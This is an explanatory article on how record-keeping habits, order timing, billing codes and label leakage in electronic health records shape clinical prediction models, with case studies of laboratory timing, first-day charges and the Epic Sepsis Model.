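# How documentation and workflow artifacts in training records shape model behavior

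## How a medical record is made and how a model learns from it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's notes, orders, test results, codes and bills. Researchers, hospitals and software companies train machine-learning models on large collections of these files. Some models estimate the risk that a patient will die or develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Others forecast diagnoses, or read and write clinical notes.

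Hospitals keep records to coordinate care, satisfy regulators and get paid, and these purposes affect what the records contain. A documentation artifact is a pattern in a record that comes from how someone wrote, coded or stored it, and not from the patient's condition. A model can learn these patterns along with the medicine, and may then do well at the hospital that supplied its training data but badly at one with different record-keeping habits. A larger and more speculative question is whether institutions' record-keeping habits also shape the general behavior of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Medicine is a good place to start studying this because hospitals date and sign nearly everything they write down.

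### From symptom to bill

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, imagine a patient who enters hospital with unexplained abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest some days later. That patient's record begins at the admission desk, and even the first entry depends on what the patient chooses to mention and what the clinician chooses to ask. Payment is already a concern at this stage. O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Diagnoses*, an account of how US hospitals turn illness into codes, describe a clerk using the admitting diagnosis to seek the insurer's approval.

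When a nurse or doctor begins to suspect a serious infection, the record may have no separate entry for that suspicion. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a clinician's first awareness is hard to observe, and that written mentions of it come late and inconsistently.

The order does leave an entry. When the doctor asks for blood cultures and a lactate test (lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen), the software records the time. But hospital protocols can also influence what is ordered. Federal rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2020), which runs the main US public insurance programs, let hospitals use standing protocols and electronic order sets, which are ready-made bundles of orders. A lactate order may therefore mean that someone is alarmed or just that the test came with the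 bundle.

Timing is the main influence on how laboratory results enter the record. Yang and colleagues note that hours can pass between the blood draw, the laboratory producing a value, and that value becoming visible on the ward. Physiology adds further delays. For example, creatinine, a standard blood marker of kidney function, can trail the actual loss of function by hours to days.

Clinicians write the notes, usually with other patients waiting, and they write for several readers. CMS requires the record to justify the admission and continued stay and to support the diagnosis. It also requires each entry to be dated, timed and authenticated. The same rules allow the original record to be released under a court order or subpoena, so a careful clinician has reason to write with a lawyer in mind. The admission history is due within 24 hours, while the final diagnosis and completed record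 may follow as late as 30 days after discharge.

After discharge, the file goes to medical coders, who translate the clinicians' words into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalog of standard diagnosis codes. Under the US rules in force since October 2026, published by the public-health agency CDC, coders rely on the provider's statement that the patient has a condition, whatever clinical criteria the provider used, and do not reassess the medical evidence. If the surgeon wrote "appendicitis" without "acute" or "chronic", the coder assigns a default code. If an inpatient's final papers call a condition "probable" or "suspected", the coder generally records it as if it existed, as the trade publication ICD10monitor explains in *When the Coding Guidelines Meet the Two Controlling Systems*. A few infections, including HIV, need confirmation. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency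 Department Diagnostic Codes* (2026) describes Tasmanian emergency departments where clinicians pick the codes themselves and coding is a lower priority than care.

The bill is prepared last. A program called a grouper sorts the codes into a payment category. Medicare, the US insurance program for older people, has paid hospitals by category since 1983, and serious additional diagnoses can move a stay into a higher payment tier, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* (2024). This creates an incentive to exaggerate diagnoses. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of a coder who records a urinary tract infection as septicemia, which raised the payment by more than $2,000 at the time of their article. They class this as falsification. The physician who attests to the codes is supposed to catch false ones, but a busy physician may barely look.

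### What training rewards

Developers of a predictive model start with past patients whose outcomes they know. The model turns each record into a probability, and a loss function scores the miss. A common choice is the logarithmic loss, which equals −log p when the event happened and −log(1 − p) when it did not, with p as the predicted probability. Giving 0.9 to a patient who dies costs about 0.1. Giving that same patient 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, over and over to bring down the average:

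average loss = (1/n) × Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the record of patient i, yᵢ is what happened to that patient, f is the model and n is the number of patients. Statisticians call the procedure empirical risk minimization.

The formula includes the record and the outcome, but not the origin of a clue. A falling blood pressure and a doctor's order count equally if they cut the average loss equally. Yang and colleagues show this formally by splitting the model's inputs into traces of staff action, A, and everything else, V. Giving the model A as well as V lowers the best achievable logarithmic loss by exactly I(W; A | V), the conditional mutual information, which is the information A provides about the outcome W beyond what V provides. The reduction depends only on how much information A adds, not on whether it comes from a new fact about the body or an opinion that a doctor formed an hour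 ago.

How much an order reveals depends on two gaps, which multiply:

P(order | ill) − P(order | well) = [P(order | worried) − P(order | not worried)] × [P(worried | ill) − P(worried | well)]

The equation applies to patients with the same V and assumes that the order is related to the illness only through the staff's worry. Suppose, as an invented example, that one patient in ten will deteriorate. Staff worry about 70% of those patients and 10% of the others, and they order lactate for 90% of the patients who worry them and 20% of the rest. They therefore order it for 69% of the patients who will deteriorate and 27% of the others. The difference, 0.42, is the gap in order rates between patients who worry staff and those who don't (0.7) times the gap in worry rates between patients who will deteriorate and those who won't (0.6). Without reading any lactate values, a model can put the risk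 at 22% for patients with an order and 4.5% for those without one. (In real hospitals, too, the hour at which staff order a test can help predict a patient's outcome without the result.) If the hospital then starts testing every patient's lactate, the gap in order rates falls to zero and the order no longer helps predict deterioration, but the old model assigns everyone a risk of 22%.

In this example, the order adds nothing to what the staff already thought, but it may still be a useful clue. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, see little use in calling a model's reliance on such clues cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why, and an algorithm cannot distinguish patterns of disease from patterns of procedure. The order's usefulness depends largely on the model's task. It is fair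 evidence for ranking patients whom staff are already investigating, but useless for raising an alarm before anyone is worried, because the order will not have been placed yet.

The outcomes a model learns to predict come from the same record as its inputs. If developers date an infection by the first antibiotic, or take a surgical complication from a grade that surgeons assign on a fixed day after the operation, staff decisions have shaped the recorded outcomes too.

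### Shortcuts, scores and tests at another hospital

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Its simplest example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed.

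The usual test could not have detected this. Developers hold out a random part of their data, train the model on the rest and score it on the held-out part. The held-out pictures have the same layout as the training pictures, so rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) can all pass. Likewise, a hospital's held-out patients went through the same wards, order sets and coding office as the patients in the training data.

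Medical studies commonly report the score as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two patients who died estimated risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three survivors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, the model orders five correctly, for an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving everyone's estimated risk leaves it unchanged, however misleading the percentages become. It also doesn't show which clues produced the ranking.

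External validation means testing a model on data from a hospital or population not used in its training. Lasko and colleagues also treat the same hospital at a later time as a new site, because practice changes. A drop in performance at the new site is a warning that the model may have relied on a shortcut, but it can have other causes. The new hospital may see a different mix of disease, define the outcome differently or file the same laboratory test under another code.

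A good result at a second hospital doesn't rule out the shortcut either. If doctors there also order lactate when they are worried about a patient, the shortcut still works and the AUROC stays high. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for a further test on predictions made before the first recorded sign that staff suspected a problem.

### Leakage, care-process signals and recording errors

Suppose a model estimates the appendicitis patient's risk of death at eight in the evening on the first day. The final codes for the stay will include septic shock and cardiac arrest, neither of which has happened yet. Training the model on those codes is leakage, the use of information that did not exist at the time of prediction. The model's performance score will be higher than any model could achieve on a real ward at that hour.

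Leakage is easy to introduce, partly because a research database may keep only the last version of each entry. Ramadan and colleagues warn about the flag that marks a condition as present on admission. Under the CDC rules, coders add this flag after they have assigned the codes, even though it looks like first-day information. Ramadan and colleagues recommend going by storage time, which is when an entry reached the EHR. Storage time would not catch a leak that Lasko and colleagues describe, in which developers cut the records of sepsis patients at the onset of sepsis but keep the whole stay for everyone else. The time since admission then helps reveal which patients had sepsis. Davis and colleagues (2023), in *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, therefore find the common advice, a "no time machine rule", too simple.

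If a doctor orders a blood culture at seven o'clock, the order is in the record at eight, and a model may properly use it then. The order is a care-process signal, which is information about what staff did or suspected that is available in time but depends on somebody having already acted. An audit of timestamps will not flag it. Deleting the orders from the data may not remove the signal, because a worried nurse also takes the patient's blood pressure more often.

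A recording error is an ordinary mistake, such as mishearing a dictated word, omitting a diagnosis, or choosing a vague code for a stroke when the chart supports a precise one. Random errors mostly add noise to the data and limit a model's performance. Systematic errors can do more harm because a model can learn the pattern. If a hospital habitually upcodes, a model trained on its records learns its billing practice along with its medicine. A care-process signal doesn't require a mistake. The seven o'clock order is accurate, and the default code for appendicitis is correct under the coding rules, so correcting errors in the data removes neither.

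### How different models take in a record

A conventional predictive model takes a table as input. Each row is a patient, or a patient at a given hour, and each column holds one item, such as age, the latest lactate value or the number of tests in the past day. The developers choose the columns and a single outcome to predict. They must also fill the empty cells, and the model can learn to use a placeholder such as −1 as a clue to the outcome.

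A medical event model reads a patient's history as a sequence. Software converts each diagnosis, prescription, test or admission into a token, a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, and arranges the tokens by date. The model learns to predict the next token, and its loss is the average of −log p over all the entries, where p is the probability it gave to the entry that came next. Developers don't have to choose an outcome in advance. To forecast a heart attack, for example, they can have the model continue a patient's history many times and count how often one appears. A model that reads a table uses the orders staff place as clues, whereas a sequence model also learns to predict them. Training therefore rewards the sequence model for predicting whatever staff will record next, including routine tests and the codes that insurers pay for.

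A language model also learns by predicting the next token, but its tokens are words and pieces of words, and it can read notes as written. Yang and colleagues caution that the loss on these tokens differs from the loss on a clinical question. They prove that a sufficiently accurate clinical predictor must use informative action traces, but that proof does not apply to a language model merely because the model is large or trained on a lot of text. Clinical notes can be included in a language model's original training or in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data. Hospital software can also paste a chart into the prompt, the text that the model receives with a request. Notes in the training data change the model's parameters and can affect any later answer, while a pasted chart leaves the parameters unchanged and affects only responses produced with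 that chart in the prompt.

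## Laboratory orders and hospital charges that predict outcomes without test results

In the invented lactate example, a model could estimate a patient's risk from an order alone. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well this works in real records. They included everyone who had at least one encounter with Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital, both in Boston, between July 2005 and July 2006, except patients over 89 and those of unknown age or sex. This left 669,452 people. Each model predicted whether the hospitals' records would show the patient as alive in July 2009.

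The study covers 272 laboratory tests. These are all the tests with a numerical result that at least 1,000 patients had that year, except HIV tests, which the researchers left out for privacy. For each patient and test, the researchers picked one occasion at random. They recorded the value and any flag marking it as high or low as result variables, and the hour and weekday of the order as timing variables. If the patient had had the same test before, they added the same details for the earlier test and counted the hours between the two tests as another timing variable.

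They then fitted generalized additive models, which add up a separate effect for each variable and allow the effects to be curved. In simplified form, the timing model was:

log-odds of survival = constant + (age, sex, race) + f₁(hour) + f₂(weekday) + f₃(hours since the last test)

The result model replaced the three timing terms with terms for the value and the flag, and a combined model included both sets. The curves matter because very high and very low values of the same test can both be associated with lower survival, a pattern that a straight line can't represent.

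### A normal result at four in the morning

The study's main example is the white blood cell count. Bacterial infections and leukemia can raise it, while bone marrow failure and some cancer treatments can lower it. Of the 227,505 patients who had the test, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients in the study. The tested patients were older on average, but after adjustment for age, sex and race, they still had 1.45 times the odds of death of untested patients.

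The results also predicted survival in the expected way. About 94% of patients with a normal count survived, compared with 87% of those with a low count and 88% of those with a high one. But the circumstances of the test could cancel or reverse this pattern:

| Normal result | Survival | Abnormal result | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested at 4 am | 85.4% | Tested at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
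| Tested on a Sunday | 87.8% | Tested on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am died about twice as often as patients with a low count at 4 pm (14.6% versus 7.0%). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them.

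Worry probably explains only part of the 4 am result. Hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review of research on daily rhythms in patient data. A 4 am blood count may therefore mean only that the patient was an inpatient. Agniel and colleagues separated inpatients from everyone else and found that inpatient status explained some but not all of the link between hour and survival. Biology may contribute too, since some laboratory values rise and fall over the day.

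These explanations are easy to confuse. The review describes how researchers first attributed a daily pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels to a biological rhythm. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to staff sampling sicker patients more often.

### Results across the 272 tests

For 233 of the 272 tests, the mere presence of an order had a statistically significant association with survival. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. Patients who had one of the other 22 were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen tests, which the two hospitals typically order at routine checkups. A model therefore has to learn why doctors usually order each test, which can differ between hospitals.

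The number of entries in a record also reflects how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia with anesthesiologists' ratings of their physical health. Patients rated class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

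Agniel and colleagues' best-known finding is that timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests. This comes from models that used two consecutive tests, which they could build for 210 of the 272 tests. The 174 excludes 36 tests for which neither timing nor results improved on age, sex and race. Timing did better for white blood cells, glucose and creatinine, while results did better for lactate and for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The best model used both timing and results for 127 of the 210 tests, so timing mostly added to the results rather than making them redundant.

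Much of timing's advantage came from the interval between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests. The value of the result was best for 56 and the hour for 47. When the researchers used only one occasion per patient, and so had no interval, the value was best for 106 tests and the hour for 104. When they repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, timing was a better predictor than results for 56 of 70 tests.

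These comparisons are between the timing of one kind of test and the results of that same test, so they don't show that timing would predict survival better than a full record, with its diagnoses, drugs and dozens of other results. Agniel and colleagues kept the models simple because they wanted to compare the two kinds of information, not to build a good predictor of survival.

### Predicting from the first day's charges

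*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) examines how much of a full-record model's performance could come from staff decisions alone. In the paper, data are clinician-initiated if they exist because a clinician made a decision or had an insight. Prescriptions, referrals, diagnoses and orders for tests that are not routine for that kind of patient all qualify. All other data are non-clinician-initiated, including routine orders and direct measurements of the body. A laboratory order can be either, but its result is always non-clinician-initiated.

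This distinction can be hard to apply. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give a blood test in the middle of the night as an example of a deliberate decision, but a test at 4 am may be part of the routine morning round. They accept that they cannot tell which individual entries in their data reflect a clinician's judgment, but they expect a model to infer this from how common each pattern of entries is.

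The data were hospital charges, the itemized services behind a bill, not diagnosis codes. One heart attack patient's first-day charges include an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, two blood cultures, aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and a bed with heart monitoring. The charges contain no test results, vital signs or notes, but a reader who knows some medicine could make a good guess at what the doctors suspected.

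The researchers used 42.9 million admissions of more than one day to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They gave one set of models only demographic data, such as age, sex and type of insurance. A second set also received details of the admission, such as whether it was an emergency. The fullest models added the charges from the first calendar day, which a recurrent neural network processed as a sequence of up to 100 items. The researchers compared these models' scores with the best scores published by Rajkomar and colleagues in 2018 for models trained on full records.

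| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the charge models as only modestly worse, which seems fair for readmission and long stays. For deaths, the gap is larger than it looks, because a model with an AUC of 0.89 misranks 11 of every 100 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, while a model with an AUC of 0.95 misranks only 5.

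The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups of models used data from different patients. Several differences put the charge models at a disadvantage. The full-record models had 24 hours of data, but the charge models had only half an hour of data for a patient admitted at 11:30 pm. Removing identifying details from the database had also made the order of events within the day unreliable. Rajkomar and colleagues tuned their models to two hospitals, using more than 200,000 hours of processor time, while a single charge model for each outcome covered all 973 hospitals.

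The charge models were also given each patient's age and type of admission, and Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that demographic and provider details alone captured most of the signal, so clinicians' decisions can't account for all of the 0.89 AUROC. Similar scores also don't prove that two models rely on the same information. A full-record model might detect failing circulation from blood pressure, while a charge model might detect it from the drugs that doctors gave in response. Finding out would require training models on the same patients with and without the traces of staff decisions.

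### The heart attack patients

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also trained a model only on heart attack patients, from hospitals with at least 100 such cases between 2013 and 2017. They compared it with the general model, trained on all kinds of patients, using heart attack admissions from 2018. The specialized model predicted outcomes better, even though it was trained on far fewer patients.

They attribute this to the same action meaning different things in different settings. Among all patients, a troponin test suggests that a doctor suspects a heart attack, and so that death is more likely. Among heart attack patients, nearly everyone has the test, so it is of little use for predicting death, and the useful clues are departures from standard treatment. A model trained on all patients has to infer which setting applies. On this account, its prognosis depends heavily on a diagnosis that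 doctors have already made.

The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. A model trained on blood pressures and test results might also do better when it specializes in one disease, but Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had no such model for comparison. They also identified the heart attack patients by payment category, which a hospital assigns after discharge, so nobody could have used it on the first day to decide which model to run. They name identifying such groups in advance as a key challenge.

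### Useful evidence or an echo of the doctor

Agniel and colleagues recommend modeling the effects of hospital routine explicitly, separately from the test results, rather than treating them as noise, and updating the models as practice changes. They think an order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, much of which isn't otherwise coded in the record. For example, they suggest that researchers with insurance claims but no laboratory values could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that doctors soon repeated.

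Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues worry more about what happens when doctors see the prediction. A model trained on clinicians' actions may be "looking over" their shoulders, quantifying a risk they already suspect. If a test for a dangerous condition comes back normal, the doctor may rule the condition out while the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor, puzzled by the warning, may then order more tests than usual. If those tests feed into the next prediction, the estimated risk could rise again even though the patient's condition hasn't changed.

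The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also see good uses for such models, including hospital-wide staffing and planning. As with the lactate order, the prediction's value depends on how it is used. A manager allocating beds can use a summary of what dozens of doctors seem to think, and a doctor starting a shift may benefit from a colleague's suspicion. The doctor who placed the order learns little from the prediction, just as a sepsis alarm does little to help a team that has already started treatment.

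Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their own scores as a minimum for models meant to guide decisions about individual patients. They say developers should show that their model beats these scores and that the improvement comes from data that clinicians did not initiate. The second condition matters more because the charge data had no reliable times of day or intervals between tests, which predicted outcomes so well in Boston. A model with access to exact times might therefore score above 0.89 and still rely on staff behavior.

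### Newer tests, including a language model

Research from 2026 confirms that timing is predictive and helps show when it stops being predictive. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) compared models given progressively more information about the same patients, a comparison the charge study lacked. The models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The simplest of the three main versions used mostly the latest measurements. The second added their trends and variability, and the third also added how often and when staff had taken them.

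Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from one hospital and tested them on later patients there and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals. At the original hospital, trends raised the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.870, and adding measurement patterns raised it to 0.876. At the other hospitals, trends raised it from 0.790 to 0.819, but adding measurement patterns did not improve it further (0.818). When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, adding the patterns made the predictions slightly but measurably worse.

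By contrast, models trained on the many hospitals benefited from measurement patterns at hospitals they had not seen and at the original one. This held even when Pike cut the training group to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients does not explain the difference. Pike suggests that training on varied measurement practices lets a model learn what they have in common. This supports Agniel and colleagues' view that the signal is usable, provided that models don't learn it from a single hospital. However, the databases also differ in their patients and definitions, and Pike could not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of variety.

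Pike also randomly removed measurements from the test records. When only a quarter of the measurements remained, models that used measurement patterns did worse than models that didn't. Retraining on similarly thinned records restored the advantage of using these patterns but made predictions from complete records worse.

Language models can learn to use timing too. In *MILM*, Chung, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on the laboratory tests and notes from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. They wrote each patient's history as a list of entries, each with a time, a test or note type, and its contents. In one version of the training, they first trained the model to predict death or a long stay from the times and types alone, then trained it on the complete lists.

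When the researchers removed the contents again for testing, the model that had completed the first stage predicted substantially better than both the original Qwen model and one trained only on complete lists. In this test, training only on complete lists improved on the original model in a database of many hospitals, but not for patients from a Boston hospital. This might mean that language models tend to make little use of timing when the results are available. But the model trained only on complete lists had no training on lists without contents, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt its predictions.

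With the contents restored, the special training made little difference. The AUROC for death at the Boston hospital was 0.813 with it and 0.808 without, a gap smaller than the typical variation between training runs. The benefit was clearer when some results were still pending at the time of prediction. Adding a record that staff had taken a test, without the result, raised the specially trained model's AUROC for death from 0.795 to 0.803 but slightly lowered its AUROC for long stays. Chung and colleagues leave to future work whether any of this holds at hospitals with different testing policies.

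Test results can also reflect clinicians' suspicions, because blood drawn just before a diagnosis may have been part of the investigation that led to it. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, checked for this in a model trained on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 cancer patients at one hospital. The model predicts which complications staff will newly record over the next two years. If it mainly detected investigations already under way, it should fail once the researchers excluded every complication recorded soon after the blood tests.

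The model still had some predictive power with a gap of 90 days. The AUROC for death barely changed, at about 0.70. It fell most for bacterial infections, by 0.062, and was lowest for type 2 diabetes, at 0.589, which is not far above chance. Part of the model's apparent ability to predict these conditions may therefore have come from investigations already in progress, although Lübberstedt and colleagues note that the gap also removes patients whose infections keep recurring. The gap does not remove every trace of staff behavior. The model receives a separate entry for each day on which staff drew blood, so its predictions can still reflect how closely they were monitoring a patient months before anyone recorded a complication.

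## Two hospital alarms that read staff behavior

The hour of a blood test can help forecast three-year survival whether or not a doctor was already worried. Alarms are harder to design, because they should tell staff something they haven't yet acted on. Two alarms used in US hospitals nevertheless draw on staff behavior. The Epic Sepsis Model seems to have done so unintentionally, while CONCERN, an early warning system that analyzes nurses' record-keeping, was designed to.

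### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of EHR software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted variables from the patient's record. It gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic developed it with pooled data from three health care organizations. Its inputs included antibiotics, a treatment that a sepsis alarm should help patients get sooner.

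Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found 0.63. The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently, so the gap doesn't show that the model relied on a shortcut. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, disagreed with Epic about when sepsis begins but did not call its analysis wrong in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

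The starting time matters because doctors don't wait for a patient to meet a formal definition of sepsis before treating them. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real patients. On average, they suggested starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard research definition. An evaluation that counts every prediction made before the patient meets Sepsis-3 may therefore include hours after treatment has begun.

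### How an order raises the score

Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures and an antibiotic at 7:00 pm for a patient who has a fever and looks unwell. When the model runs again at 7:20, the record includes the antibiotic. If antibiotics had a weight of 1.1 (an invented figure), the model's estimated odds of sepsis would triple, raising the estimated risk from 5% to about 14% and putting the patient over the alert threshold. At 7:55 a lab result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who counts all predictions before 7:55 will credit the model with a warning 35 minutes in advance, even though the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alarm.

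Enough cases like this can produce a respectable AUROC by themselves. Consider a hypothetical model that scores patients only by whether they have an antibiotic order, with a higher score for those who do. Half of the sepsis patients get the order before they meet the criteria, and a tenth of the other patients get one at some point. If each pair contains one sepsis patient and one patient without sepsis, only the sepsis patient has an order in 45% of pairs (0.5 × 0.9), and the model ranks these correctly. Only the other patient has one in 5% of pairs (0.5 × 0.1), and the model ranks these incorrectly. The remaining 50% are ties, which count as half correct, so the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. It drops to 0.50 if the evaluator counts only predictions made before the order.

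Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, ran this kind of check on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them involving sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that staff suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers took the model's highest score for each hospitalization before each of three cutoff times.

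| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first of the four orders, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model was no better than guessing. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients in the study.

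The result of 0.47 is slightly below chance, possibly because the method uses each patient's highest score. For patients with neither sepsis nor any of the four orders, it counts every score until discharge, which may cover several days. For sepsis patients, it counts scores only up to the first order, which often comes within hours of admission. A patient with more scores has more chances of a high one, so this method can rank sepsis patients too low.

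The choice of order also affected the result. When Kamran and colleagues cut off predictions at the blood culture order, the AUROC was 0.53, the lowest for any single kind of order. They suggest doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Cutting off at the fluid order left the AUROC at 0.61, but this cutoff removed few predictions, because fewer than a third of sepsis patients had a fluid order and half of those orders came at least four minutes after the patient met the criteria. The result therefore doesn't show that fluid orders reveal little about what doctors think.

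The model's use of orders does not explain all of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Records also contain less data early in a stay. The median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

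The Epic model lost 0.06 more than the comparison model, which is consistent with it depending on orders. The gap is only a rough measure of that dependence, because the models differ in other ways and even vital signs partly reflect staff concern. Becker's reported that Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspected that some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". An Epic spokesperson replied that organizations with different workflows had studied the same model and published on its benefits for patients. Both could be right, since an alarm that reflects one doctor's suspicion might still prompt the rest of the team to act faster.

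### The updated model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up many small decision trees instead of using a logistic regression, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. They also needed a recognition proxy, a recorded event that stands in for the unrecorded moment when staff began to suspect a condition. They used the earliest antibiotic, lactate or culture order, or the time the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria if no order came before then.

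The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions before Sepsis-3 and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions before the recognition proxy. It fell by no more than 0.03 at any health system. Among sepsis patients the model flagged in time, the median warning before the proxy ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the problem.

The old model is the most useful comparison because it ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC before Sepsis-3 was between 0.65 and 0.84, and Wong and colleagues report that, unlike the new model, it did not maintain even moderate performance against clinician recognition. The choice of patients and the definition of sepsis therefore can't explain the new model's advantage. But Epic changed several things at once, and all four health systems had tuned the new model to their own data, so the study doesn't show which change helped.

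The new figures may still overstate the model's accuracy. The study's version of Sepsis-3 requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it excludes patients whose infections staff never noticed, the ones an alarm could help most. Staff could also see the new model's alerts during the study, and an alert could prompt the orders that later confirm it. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model.

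Another concern is that the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no complete blood count, a routine test that includes white blood cells. It did so because Epic advises against using the model's first-hour scores for patients without that test. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The alarm may be more useful at hospitals that draw blood quickly.

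The results also depend on how researchers count predictions. The figures above use one result per encounter. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed at any later point in the stay, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that many researchers evaluate sepsis alarms per patient, so published scores may look better than scores for individual predictions would. False alarms were also common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

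In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the improved version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### CONCERN, an alarm built on nurses' worry

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), addresses a problem described in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021). Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs change, and they add comments to the record, but colleagues rarely look at these. On a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a colored sheet at the front, but electronic records have no equally visible way to flag a concern.

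The trial protocol by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) describes how the system works. The software looks back over the past 12 hours and counts how often nurses took vital signs, commented on them and wrote notes. It also uses the content of the notes, the times of these actions, and any medication that nurses withheld or gave from an "as needed" prescription. A logistic regression combines these into a score, which doctors and nurses see as a color in their patient list. The designers set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. Patients stay gray until they have 12 hours of history.

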